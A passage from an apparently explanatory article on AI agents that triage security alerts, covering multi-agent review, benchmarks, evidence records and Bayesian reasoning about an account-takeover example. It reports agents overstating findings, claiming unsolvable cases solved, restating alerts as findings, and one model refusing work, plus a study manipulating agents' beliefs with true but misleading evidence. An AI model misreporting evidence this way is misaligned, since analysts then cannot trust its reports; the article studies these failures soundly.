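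The Adversary's objections are good, and an analyst could check each against the ledger in a minute or two. But they don't quite establish that the logins were harmless. Someone who had taken over a computer inside the company and knew Blake's password could leave the same seven entries. No one in the exchange checked what program was running at that address. The ledger makes this gap easy to see, and an analyst could close it by checking the computer or calling Blake.

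### What the second AI contributed

On the full set of 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks, or 3.1 per cent, compared with 91 for Direct-Prompt. It escalated 18.4 per cent of all alerts, close to the share that were real attacks, and 12 of its 230 escalations were false alarms. Processing an alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11 on average, roughly the same as CoVe. AIDA ran an average of 4.79 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one.

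Most of this improvement seems to have come before the challenge and the judgement. The Strategist had already cut the missed attacks to seven before any other agent received its thesis, and the review did not turn any of its dismissals into escalations. The Judge overruled the Strategist on 31 alerts, all harmless ones that the Strategist had proposed to escalate. The review therefore removed 31 false alarms and introduced no errors, which is a far better record than self-review had.

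The Judge never sent a case back for more evidence either. With GPT-4.1, every investigation ended in the first round.

An ablation, in which the researchers removed one role at a time, supports the same conclusion. It used 300 of the alerts, 54 of which were attacks. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall that Tsegai and colleagues report.

| Agents | Which one decides | Attacks missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
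|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | Strategist | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | Judge | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed as many attacks as the full system, at less than a fifth of the cost. The only statistically clear difference was between the full system, which raised one false alarm, and the version without a Judge, which raised nine. In that version the Adversary makes the final decision, so the result supports not leaving the decision to the agent whose job is to object. The results don't show that the Adversary helps, since the version with a Judge and no Adversary did about as well as the full system with less than half the tokens, and the small differences between them could be chance.

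The Strategist's instructions are a likely reason it did so much better than Direct-Prompt, which used the same model and search tools. Under those instructions, the model should treat a missed attack as worse than a false alarm, try other search terms when the first ones find nothing, and not take the lack of related events as evidence that a scan is harmless. The instructions also explain that for a scan, the alert's own contents, such as the requested path or the name of the visitor's software, may be the only sign of an attack. This advice suits the test very well, because nearly all the attacks in it are web scans. The appendix does not include the instructions for the other five approaches, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain Direct-Prompt would have achieved with a few extra sentences.

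### How far the result carries

The attacks in this test are unusually uniform. Two web-server rules, both triggered by requests that the server rejected as faulty, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed everything else would have caught 97.8 per cent of the attacks with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. Nobody could have known to use that filter in advance, and in a real SOC many harmless visitors trigger such rules. But because the attacks are so uniform, the headline figure mostly measures how well AIDA recognises one kind of activity. AIDA caught only one of the five attack alerts from other phases.

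Tsegai and colleagues also tuned the agents' instructions on 170 separate alerts from the same scenario. They ran a fairer test, with the instructions unchanged, on a second scenario with more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attacks there and raised two false alarms. This is encouraging, but 20 attacks is a small sample, and both scenarios come from the same family of datasets.

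The alert for the one attack it missed in the second scenario concerned a single web request in a directory-enumeration sweep. The Strategist searched for the requested path, which occurred only once in the sweep, so the search returned only the original alert. The Strategist proposed dismissal, and the Adversary and the Judge agreed. All three were reading the same incomplete evidence, and the Adversary had no way to look for more. Adding reviewers does little to correct a badly chosen search unless one of them notices what is missing.

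Attacks also made up 18 per cent of this sample, but they are much rarer in practice. AIDA raised a false alarm on about 1.2 per cent of harmless alerts. If its error rates carried over to the SOC in the earlier example, with 20 attacks among 10,000 alerts, about one in seven of its escalations would be a real attack. Triaging all 10,000 alerts would cost about $1,100.

Another limit is that the comparison of the five approaches used GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. Nobody has repeated it on a newer model, so it is unknown whether current models still draw such strong conclusions from an empty search. The researchers also ran AIDA with five models that anyone can download, and the results varied widely. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, scored the same as GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts. Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size, missed more than 90 per cent of the attacks, and the further rounds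 its Judge requested made 33 correct verdicts wrong and corrected 18 wrong ones.

The study also did not involve any analysts. An analyst could probably use the ledger to check a verdict, since it holds the evidence, the claim, the objection and the decision in order. Tsegai and colleagues leave to future work whether the ledger would make analysts faster or more accurate.

### Tests with newer models

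Results on other benchmarks range from almost perfect to very poor. Much of the difference seems to depend on how much of the evidence the agent has to find itself.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) includes one of the easier tests, the alert-triage part of SIABench, which is built from 135 network alerts. Each alert came with a file of the relevant traffic, so the agent did not have to search a SIEM. GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly in one dataset and 34 of 35 in another, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 96 and 31. Of the 55 attacks in the two datasets, GPT-5 caught 52 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 54, whereas the best of the five approaches on ALERT-BENCH caught about 60 per cent of attacks. But the models tested on SIABench are newer, and its triage task leaves out the SIEM search, where many of the ALERT-BENCH investigations failed.

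SIABench also has a harder part, with 25 incidents and 229 questions about what the attacker did. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, correctly answered about 82 per cent of the questions in an average incident, but got every question right in only 8 of the 25. For both Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the most common cause of failure was an earlier mistake. For example, an agent that fails to extract a malicious document from the network traffic then gets every question about that document wrong. It therefore makes sense for an analyst to start by checking the earliest step that the others depend on.

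The right verdict doesn't guarantee a good investigation either. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Amazon Web Services, replayed attacks based on real incidents in cloud accounts and tested the team's own agent on 794 cases. The agent recognised 97.1 per cent of the attacks but correctly dismissed only 73.4 per cent of the false alarms. The team also counted novel findings, which are relevant facts that were not in the alert and that the agent could discover only by searching. If an alert reports stolen credentials, a novel finding might be which files the thief then opened.

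By that measure the agent found 41.9 per cent of what it should have. This figure may be too high, because the same paper's results for four types of attack range from 18.0 to 41.9 per cent, and an overall average can't equal the highest of them. Weighted by the number of cases, they average about 34 per cent. But the scoring relied on overlapping words, so it may have missed findings that the agent phrased differently. Either way, an agent can be right about nearly every attack and still leave out most of the evidence that would let someone else confirm it. Begimher and colleagues call the extreme case "alert parroting", in which the agent restates the alert as though it were a finding. The human analysts who gave "Suspected Botnet" as their reason did much the same.

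*APTInvestBench* (2026) applies the same rules to the available logs, the agent's search results, and the records cited in its report. Comparing the three shows whether evidence was missing from the logs, the agent failed to look for it, or the agent found it but left it out. Agents with similar overall coverage could differ greatly in how many of the attacker's actions they backed with a citation.

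Newer models seem to search more efficiently. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave agents 31 questions about two attacks recorded in Splunk logs. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9 per cent of the points with 603 tool calls over the whole test, and Claude Fable 5 earned 88.4 per cent with 309. DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,938 calls but earned 73.9 per cent, so, as on ALERT-BENCH, more searching did not mean better answers.

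Those scores should be heavily discounted because the questions and logs have been public since 2017. When Kassianik and colleagues gave the models only the questions and no tools, Opus 4.8 still earned 50.0 per cent of the points, presumably in large part from memory. Fable 5 earned only 14.6 per cent that way, so more of its score probably reflects investigation. An agent that already knows the answer can also write a convincing account of how it found the answer, which is a good reason to test agents on unpublished incidents.

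AI agents score lower when they have to look beyond the alerts. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models copies of the disks of ten hacked machines, along with the security alerts from each. Between 60 and 70 per cent of the attackers' actions had raised no alert. The models averaged 75.4 per cent at finding malicious files, processes and addresses, but only 58.8 per cent at finding the hidden mechanisms that let an attacker back in after a restart. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best detection score, 79.0 per cent, although it refused to work on one of the machines and was one of the three models that graded the reports. No model found and fixed everything on any machine.

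The task is harder still when there is no alert to start from. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked them to identify the malicious events. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 3.8 per cent of them. This suggests that a report from such an agent may omit much of what the attacker did, even if everything in it is true. The figure does not predict how often an agent would misjudge an alert, because the task was threat hunting rather than triage.

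Agents in real SOCs can also err towards calling activity malicious. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that drafts ticket reports in a working SOC. In all seven tickets where the companion and the analyst reached opposite verdicts, the companion said malicious and the analyst said benign. Six of these disagreements were judgement calls, and five of the six depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when the traffic matched a malicious signature.

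The seventh was a plain mistake. A Windows computer had contacted a legitimate public service that tells visitors their own internet address. Some password-stealing malware uses the same service, so a rule had raised an alert. The alert linked to a VirusTotal page about one such piece of malware as background. The companion mistook that malware for something found on the computer, looked it up, and reported that the traffic matched the malware's behaviour.

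AIDA's Adversary has instructions to look for this kind of error, a claim in the thesis that no evidence supports. In this case a careful reader could catch the error without an Adversary, because the companion wrote in its draft that it had found no matching process on the computer.

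## What evidence should the record contain?

An analyst can check a factual claim if the investigation record links the claim to the log entries that support it and gives enough detail to repeat the search that found them.

### From a sentence back to the log

An assessment of the clerk's ticket might contain the sentence "At 02:14, the account signed in from an address it had never used before." One log entry can establish the sign-in, but supporting "never" requires a search of all the account's earlier sign-ins. If the agent searched only the past 30 days, it should write only that the account had not used the address during that period.

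To retrace a claim like this, an analyst needs:

- the log store and the particular log that the agent searched, such as the mail service's sign-in log
- the exact text of the query, including its filters and any limit on the number of results
- the time window, its time zone, and the time when the agent ran the search
- the number of entries that came back, with a copy of them or identifiers that will still work later
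- the sentence in the assessment that rests on those entries

If the record says only "I checked the sign-in logs", the analyst has to guess which filters the AI system used. A query for "the last 24 hours" returns different entries the next day. Time zone errors are harder to notice. If the company is in Berlin and its SIEM stores times in UTC, the clerk's 02:14 sign-in appears at 01:14 in winter, so a search from 02:00 to 02:30 UTC would miss it.

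A link to a live dashboard also stops showing the evidence eventually, because the SIEM deletes old entries. Copying the few entries that matter into the record avoids this problem and preserves them if an intruder later tampers with the log.

The prepared queries in the workflow by Eilertsen and colleagues settle many of these details in advance. One, for example, ranks the addresses behind the most alerts. The software adds the time window. The model can also write one database query of its own, and it chooses the keywords for a text search. Every database query returns at most five rows, so a reader who doesn't know the limit may see five addresses and assume there were no others.

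In one run, the model reported 286 failed logins for a user called daryl, all from the address 127.0.0.1, and its summary listed that address as an indicator of compromise. An analyst can recount the entries, and would also notice that 127.0.0.1 is the address every computer uses for itself, so the entries do not show where the attempts began.

To test the workflow, Eilertsen and colleagues used two half-hour sets of web-server logs, one from an attack and one from a quiet period. They ran each of four models 100 times on each set. When the models received only the alert and an overview of the logs, none of the 400 runs on the attack data judged it malicious. With the workflow, 92.5 per cent did. On the quiet data, the workflow's verdict was benign in 226 of 400 runs, uncertain in 172 and malicious in two. GPT-5-mini recognised the attack every time but answered "uncertain" in all 100 of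 its quiet runs. The repeated runs cover only one attack and one quiet period, so they show how stable the answers are but very little about how the workflow would handle other attacks.

### When a search returns nothing

The three searches in the clerk's case had different outcomes, and each calls for something different in the record.

| Outcome | In the clerk's case | What to record besides the query |
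|---|---|---|
| Successful search | The sign-in log contains the 02:14 entry | The entries, their total number, and whether a limit cut the list short |
| Empty result | The laptop search finds no matches | Whether the log covered that laptop at that time |
| Failed query | The change-ticket query times out | The error message, any retries, and the question still open |

For each run, the record should count how many queries the model planned, how many ran without an error, and how many returned at least one row, as Eilertsen and colleagues' software does. If those numbers are five, four and three, one query failed and one returned no rows. To show which queries these were, the record also needs a status beside each query, as in AIDA's ledger. Empty searches matter because Tsegai and colleagues found that agents dismissed attacks far more often after them.

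An empty result is evidence of absence only if the activity would probably have left an entry that the search could find. For the clerk's laptop, this depends on several facts:

- Coverage: the laptop was sending logs to the SIEM at 02:14, and they included the kind of activity in question. A laptop may report sign-ins but not which programs ran.
- Retention: the SIEM still holds entries from that night.
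- Clock accuracy: the laptop's clock was right, or the record gives the error. If the clock was two hours slow, the entries would be around 00:14.
- Delay: the entries had time to arrive before the agent searched.

A control search can test much of this at once. The analyst searches the same log for something that certainly happened, such as the clerk's sign-in to the laptop the previous morning. If that entry is missing too, the empty result is not evidence that the event didn't happen. A control from closer to 02:14 is better, because the laptop may have stopped sending logs after that sign-in.

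An empty search result can change the odds much more if the laptop was sending logs. Suppose it was, and that the search would find a matching entry 80 per cent of the time if the clerk was working on the laptop at 02:14, and never if the clerk was away. Finding nothing then cuts the odds that the clerk was working there to a fifth of what they were. If the laptop was sending no logs, the search would find nothing either way, and the odds would not change. If the analyst thinks it equally likely that the laptop was or wasn't sending logs, the odds fall by only 40 per cent.

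The analyst also has to ask which hypothesis the empty result counts against. Someone who used the clerk's stolen password on another computer would leave nothing on the laptop, so an agent is wrong to cite the empty search as evidence against an attack. If the laptop was sending logs, the empty result strengthens the case for a takeover, because it makes it less likely that the clerk was working late on the laptop.

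Missing logs are a common problem. For *SHERAGENT*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) worked with the security operations center (SOC) of a large internet company and built an agent that traces an alert back to the attacker's point of entry. The agent uses a provenance graph, which connects programs, files and network addresses through timestamped logged actions such as "created" or "launched".

In one case, an alert reported that Python had contacted a malicious address, but the logs had no entry for the script Python was running. SherAgent found the script's name in a logged command and worked out that the script was a renamed text file. To find where the text file came from, it searched for the filename without its extension. That did not help, so it searched for the folder name, "Revit", and found an archive called Revit.zip and the program that had downloaded it.

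The record of such a case should include failed searches. Without them, a reader would not know that the connection between the archive and the script depends partly on a folder name. When no log entry connects two steps, SherAgent joins them with a link labelled "potential correlation", so a reader can tell an inferred connection from a logged one.

Li and colleagues tested SherAgent on 175 cases with a traceable entry point, 125 of which had gaps in the logs. Over three runs, it found the right entry point 92.2 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for the company's earlier LLM tool. They added 25 cases that nobody could have solved from the logs, chosen because the earlier tool had claimed to solve them. SherAgent claimed to solve two or three of these per run, and the earlier tool 17 to 22. SherAgent has since handled 53,849 real alerts, and the SOC's staff confirmed the result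 in more than 96 per cent of the 980 they checked. These scores measure whether the tools found the entry point, but not whether every link on the way there was right.

Expired logs caused 61.8 per cent of SherAgent's errors, while unsupported judgements by the model caused only 3.6 per cent. An investigation record should therefore give the retention period of each log. If the SIEM keeps entries for 30 days and the earliest sign of the intruder is 30 days old, the analyst can see that the intrusion may have begun earlier.

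### Three tests for a citation

Once a claim has a link to log entries, an analyst can test the link in three ways:

1. Existence: is the cited entry really in the log?
2. Match: does the entry contain what the claim attributes to it?
3. Sufficiency: are the cited entries together enough to support the conclusion?

Software can run the existence test, and it can run the match test for simple values such as times and addresses. Testing sufficiency usually takes judgement and knowledge of the organisation.

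Suppose the agent on the clerk's ticket writes "An intruder took over the account and used it to redirect invoices", and cites the sign-in and the mail rule. Both entries exist and match what the agent reported about them. One shows a sign-in at 02:14 from a hosting company's address, and the other shows a new forwarding rule at 02:21. But the clerk could have produced the same entries by working through a VPN, and so could the IT department by running an authorised job, so the entries are not sufficient evidence for the agent's claim.

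The entries do not establish that the same person signed in and created the forwarding rule. The clerk's account may have had another session open on a different device, and the rule may have come from there. If the mail service logs session identifiers, the analyst can compare them for the two entries. Until then, the evidence shows only that the account signed in from an unfamiliar address and that a forwarding rule appeared in its mailbox seven minutes later.

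Someone can exploit this gap on purpose. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports experiments in which true observations led agents to accept claims that the observations did not support. In a case about a hostage crisis in Sydney, the number 13 appeared alongside reports about hostages, and the agent took it to be the number of hostages. Checking each observation separately would not have revealed the problem, because each one was true. The acceptance rate for unsupported claims was 77.0 per cent with the full procedure and 26.8 per cent with a single agent and one prompt.

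### Quotations and structured evidence

One way to stop an agent from inventing evidence is to make it quote the source data. *Holmes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic to make it unavailable. Software first condenses the captured traffic into an "Evidence Pack" of statistics, a few sample packets and any readable text. The model must then support its verdict with two to six pieces of evidence, each with a word-for-word quotation from the pack. An invented quotation is easy to detect because a text search of the pack will not find it.

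Holmes reached some wrong conclusions even though its evidence was genuine. Chen and colleagues replayed attacks for 15 minutes and published ten representative incidents, and Holmes identified six of them correctly. Its confidence in the four wrong answers ranged from 0.85 to 0.95 and averaged 0.92, slightly above the 0.87 average for its correct answers, but ten incidents are too few to show a pattern.

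In one of the four errors, about 97.7 per cent of the packets were bare acknowledgements (ACKs), as in an ACK flood, but Holmes reported a SYN flood, which consists of requests to open a connection. The evidence in the log was real and contradicted the verdict, so an analyst who knew the two terms could use the record to catch the error in seconds. Two of the other errors were milder, because Holmes recognised the general kind of attack but did not name the specific one.

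Holmes used a small model with seven billion parameters, and a larger one might do better. Chen and colleagues don't compare Holmes with a version that lacks the quotation rule, so it is unclear how much fabrication the rule prevents.

Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, keep the LLM out of the investigation altogether. A separate defence system detects the attack, estimates which stage it has reached and chooses a response. It passes the LLM a structured set of facts: the probability of each stage, the key events and their times, and the reason for the response. The LLM turns these into a report. Software then splits the report into individual claims and looks for each one among the facts. The score is

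supported claims ÷ all claims

and if it falls below 0.8, the LLM has to write the report again. Phan and colleagues call this score faithfulness, but it measures agreement with the supplied facts and not what led a model to its answer.

DeepFaith's reports scored 0.92, meaning that 8 per cent of their claims were unsupported. The same LLM without these controls scored 0.68, with 32 per cent unsupported. DeepFaith scored 0.86 without the final check and rewrite, so most of the improvement came from how it supplied the facts and instructed the model.

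The comparison also included a filled-in template, which invented events slightly less often than DeepFaith (5.2 against 6.1 per cent) but left out critical evidence at a rate of 22.5 per cent. The template only copies the supplied facts into fixed sentences, yet 28 per cent of its claims counted as unsupported, so the software that matches claims to facts may be missing some genuine support.

The 0.8 threshold gives every claim equal weight. A report with ten claims passes if two have no support, and one of those two could be the claim that the attacker reached the database server. For a security assessment, it would make more sense to reject any report whose main conclusion lacks support, even if its average meets the threshold.

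A bigger limitation is that DeepFaith compares the report with the defence system's output rather than with the logs. In the worked example, that system gives a probability of 0.78 that the attacker is moving from one machine to another. A report that repeats this estimate counts as supported even if the estimate is wrong. For an analyst to check the estimate, the record would have to link each structured fact to the log entries it came from.

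### What a linkage rate leaves out

For *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) collected several thousand investigations from working SOCs. For each alert, the dataset includes the original data, the analyst's actions, the queries, the tool outputs and the final decision, so a reader can follow a human investigation step by step and see which tool output came before each decision.

CORTEX is a team of agents. One chooses the type of investigation, others gather evidence with the SOC's tools, and another combines the results into a report. On alerts that needed action, CORTEX had an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. F1 combines the share of flagged alerts that needed action with the share of alerts needing action that were flagged. The false-positive rate fell from 24.9 to 14.2 per cent, but the median time per alert rose from 45 to 152 seconds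 and the number of tokens from about 4,200 to 23,600.

These figures all describe the verdicts or their cost. Wei and colleagues say that CORTEX's reports contain explicit evidence links, but they do not measure how often the linked evidence supports the claim. Their dataset would be a good one for measuring this.

According to Nie and colleagues, the evaluation of Cognitive SOC, a system by Sheikhi and colleagues, measures evidence linkage and citation coverage as well as whether the classifications are right. These measures are useful because without a link, the analyst has no evidence to open. But a linkage rate of 99.6 per cent would mean only that 996 of every 1,000 statements had evidence attached, not that the evidence supported them. The account-takeover sentence in the clerk's case would count as a success because it has two links.

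A linkage rate also doesn't reflect what the report omits. If the agent left out the failed change-ticket query, the rate would not fall. An agent could raise its rate by writing fewer sentences and including only facts that are easy to cite. The four statements without evidence might also be the ones that matter most, such as the verdict.

*LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for investigation agents, deals with omissions by scoring the report and the investigation separately. The report score covers whether the expected addresses and domains appear and whether the agent reached the expected findings. An LLM judges the findings, and its judgements matched a manual check in 98 of 100 cases. The investigation score measures event recall, the share of the attack's events that came up in the agent's searches. An agent that never found most of the attack would score badly on event recall even if it attached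 evidence to every sentence of its report.

A SOC can calculate event recall for a staged attack but not for a live ticket, where nobody has a complete list of what the attacker did. For live tickets, a reviewer could sample claims and report separate pass rates for existence, match and sufficiency, which would be more informative than a single linkage rate.

### When the evidence is another tool's verdict

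Many links in a record lead to another tool's assessment, such as a risk score or a VirusTotal result. These citations easily pass the existence and match tests because the tool did return that result. But the result is a conclusion about the evidence, and the analyst may be unable to see how the tool reached it.

CORTEX's rules include examples of both kinds of evidence. One rule flags an account that signs in from two places more than 500 miles apart without enough time to travel between them. An analyst can check this with the two log entries and a map, although a VPN could still explain it. Another rule flags a cloud login with a risk score above 1,000 and recent activity. To check that score, the analyst would need the entries behind it and the method used to calculate it.

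Two tools that agree may not be independent. If a detection rule and a reputation service both took a domain name from the same threat report, the second match adds almost no evidence. A record that names the source behind each verdict lets the analyst notice the shared source.

LLMs can accept such verdicts too readily, especially reassuring ones. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave LLMs functions from real C and C++ programs and asked whether each had a security flaw. The models also received notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were true. Others were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, or false alarms that an existing one was missing. The models could check every note against the code.

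One false assurance was that line 12 checked whether a number was negative, but the line contained only an instruction to leave the function. Reading the line would have exposed the error.

Deepseek-chat found 75 per cent of the flawed functions when given true notes and 64 per cent when given false assurances about the same operations. For four of seven other models, the drop was between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy, and deepseek-chat's accuracy on the repaired functions rose from 67 to 79 per cent, apparently because the alarm made it look for the check, which it then found.

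Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. The most promising instruction, which presented assurances as claims to verify, failed when Liu and Gao repeated the test on new functions. Checking each note against the code in a separate model call worked better. When deepseek-chat was then shown which notes had failed, its accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points on new functions. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

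These were isolated functions with deliberately false notes. The models could disprove a false alarm because they had the code, but a SOC agent often has only the alert and some logs. False alarms can therefore mislead a SOC agent too, as happened with the university agent's SQL injection ticket.

Still, the result is a good reason to check reassuring evidence, such as "No detections" on VirusTotal, before closing an alert. 3CX's staff relied on that verdict twice. For each tool verdict, the record should state which tool produced it, when, and what the tool examined, and include the underlying log entry if one exists. In the clerk's case, an address database might list the 02:14 address as part of a VPN service that the company uses. Before dismissing the alert, the analyst should check the VPN's own log for a session by the clerk at that time.

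## Which alternative explanations should the record include?

An investigation record should include every realistic explanation for the activity, even harmless ones, because evidence that fits an attack often fits something else just as well. For example, a clerk's sign-in from a hosting company could come from an account takeover, a VPN or a job run by IT.

Evidence is diagnostic if it is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gives the example of a patient with a high temperature. The fever is good evidence that the patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause fever. Much of what makes an alert look alarming is weak evidence of an attack for the same reason. Activity at an odd hour or from an unfamiliar address is consistent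 with an attack, but it also appears in many of the harmless alerts in the queue.

### Heuer's eight steps

Heuer observed that analysts tend to pick the answer that seems most likely, look for evidence that supports it, and stop once they find some. They may never notice that the same evidence fits other answers. He designed a procedure called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to counter this habit, and describes its eight steps in a chapter of the same name, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*:

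1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence for and against each one, including assumptions and anything that is missing. If the IT department ran a job on the clerk's mailbox, for example, there should be a change ticket.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Work along each row, marking how well that piece of evidence fits each hypothesis.
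4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and move any evidence that doesn't help to distinguish them to a separate list.
5. Work down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Find the few pieces of evidence that the conclusion depends on, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is, and why the less likely ones lost.
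8. Name future findings that would change the conclusion.

Below is a possible matrix for the clerk's ticket. In this example, the agent has also searched the laptop's log for password-stealing malware and found none. The ratings run from 2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent).

| Evidence | Account takeover | Clerk using a VPN | IT job |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign-in succeeded | 1 | 1 | 1 |
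| The address is new and belongs to a hosting company | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A new rule forwards invoices outside the company | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| The malware search found nothing | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the negative ratings | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The first row has the same rating in every column, so step 4 removes it. The failed change-ticket query has no row because it produced no evidence, but the record should still list it as a gap.

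Heuer distinguishes disproved hypotheses, which have evidence against them, from unproven ones, which only lack evidence in their favour. He advises analysts to keep considering unproven hypotheses. The IT job explanation is unproven because the query that might have found a change ticket timed out.

Heuer's example is India's nuclear tests in 1998. The US intelligence community had reported no indication that India would test soon, but a country hiding its preparations would also give no indication. Logs that show no sign of an intruder present the same problem, because the intruder may have deleted the entries. Heuer suggests that before analysts write that there is no evidence of something, they should ask whether they could realistically expect to see any.

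### What the ACH score leaves out

Adding up only the negative ratings can favour a hypothesis that has little evidence for it. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five pieces of evidence. Hypothesis A has the ratings 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B ranks higher, even though four of the five pieces of evidence strongly favour A and only one weakly favours B.

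Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white". But a single piece of evidence rarely refutes a hypothesis about a particular event. The forwarding rule makes it unlikely that the clerk was just working late, but the clerk may have had a reason to create it.

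The score also depends on where each analyst draws the line between −1 and −2. Suppose three analysts agree that five pieces of evidence count mildly against A and that three pieces count more strongly against B. All three give A a score of −5. The first rates each of the three pieces against B at −2, for a total of −6, and so prefers A. The second uses −2 twice and −1 once, which makes a tie. The third uses −1 throughout and prefers B. (Mandel and colleagues print the first and third results the wrong way round, but their point stands.)

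Heuer calls the ranking rough and tells analysts not to let the matrix dictate their conclusion. As an optional refinement, he suggests replacing each rating with the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. This probability is called a likelihood, and Bayes' rule combines it with how probable each hypothesis was to begin with, which ACH leaves out.

### The clerk's case in numbers

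For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' rule is

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before anyone considers the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood. P(E) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the final probabilities add up to 1.

The figures below are invented. The assumed priors for a finance account being active in the middle of the night are 2 per cent for a takeover, 90 per cent for the owner working through a VPN, and 8 per cent for an IT job. The calculation also assumes that the two clues are independent given each hypothesis, so their likelihoods can be multiplied. For example, if the clerk was using a VPN, a sign-in from a new address would not change the probability of a forwarding rule.

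| | Account takeover | Clerk using a VPN | IT job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Likelihood of the sign-in | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood of the mail rule | 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Product of the three | 0.00360 | 0.00036 | 0.00024 |
| Probability after both clues | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |

The probability of a takeover rises from 2 to about 86 per cent, almost entirely because of the mail rule. The sign-in alone would raise it only to 5.6 per cent, although a sign-in at 02:14 from an unknown address at a hosting company may sound more alarming than a mailbox setting.

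The malware search, which found nothing, may also change the estimate. Suppose such a search finds nothing in half of all takeovers, since an intruder can steal a password without touching the laptop, and in 98 per cent of harmless cases. If the laptop's log was working, the empty result lowers the probability of a takeover to about 75 per cent. If the laptop was sending no logs, the probability stays at 86 per cent. If there is an even chance that the log was working, the probability is 82 per cent.

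If a search of the laptop found no record of the clerk's own activity, the probability of a takeover would instead rise from 86 to 92 per cent. This assumes that the log was working, that the search had the same 80 per cent chance of finding an entry as before, and that the clerk was away in the other two cases.

The matrix gave a takeover and an IT job the same score, −1. Applied to the same evidence, including the malware search, Bayes' rule gives the takeover a probability of 75 per cent and the IT job 10 per cent. The scores are the same because the matrix assigns −1 both to a malware search that finds nothing, which happens in half of all takeovers, and to a forwarding rule that only one IT job in 100 would create.

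The answer also depends heavily on the priors. Without the malware search, and with the VPN hypothesis absorbing any change in the takeover prior, the results are:

- If takeovers have a prior of 10 per cent, the final probability is 97 per cent.
- At 2 per cent, it is 86 per cent.
- At 0.2 per cent, it is 37 per cent.
- At 0.02 per cent, it is 6 per cent.

The other priors also affect the result. If the IT department had announced mailbox work for that night, the analyst might give an IT job a prior of 50 per cent and the VPN 48 per cent. The probability of a takeover would then be 68 per cent. An analyst who disagrees with the agent about a prior can change it and see whether the decision changes. Often it won't, because even a 37 per cent chance of a takeover is a good reason to call the clerk.

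A prior has to be the probability of an explanation before the clues are taken into account. If a SOC takes its prior from past alerts about forwarding rules, the prior already reflects the forwarding rule, so the calculation must not count the rule again as evidence.

The least certain likelihood here is probably the 0.002 for a clerk creating such a rule while working late. If the true figure is 0.02, the probability of a takeover falls to 48 per cent. The SOC can estimate this figure by counting how often finance staff create rules that forward mail outside the company.

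The independence assumption can also fail. If the agent counts two tools' alerts about the same sign-in as separate clues, the 86 per cent rises to 94. ACH does not prevent this error. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, cite an experiment in which people using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so even more when the overlap was easier to see.

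Finally, the calculation gives no probability to hypotheses that nobody listed, such as the clerk setting up a fraud. If that hypothesis has a prior of 0.1 per cent, subtracted from the VPN hypothesis's prior, and likelihoods of 0.3 for the sign-in and 0.5 for the rule, its posterior probability is about 3 per cent and the takeover's is 83 per cent. The change is small, but an analyst who suspects fraud might want to speak to the clerk's manager before calling the clerk.

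### Does ACH lead to better judgements?

The US and British governments both recommend ACH in handbooks for intelligence analysts. The American handbook calls it highly effective but, as Mandel and colleagues point out, cites no evidence for this.

A randomised trial tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had been in the job for an average of 14 months. Half took a half-day course in ACH and then had to use it. The other half could use any method they liked, and took the course afterwards.

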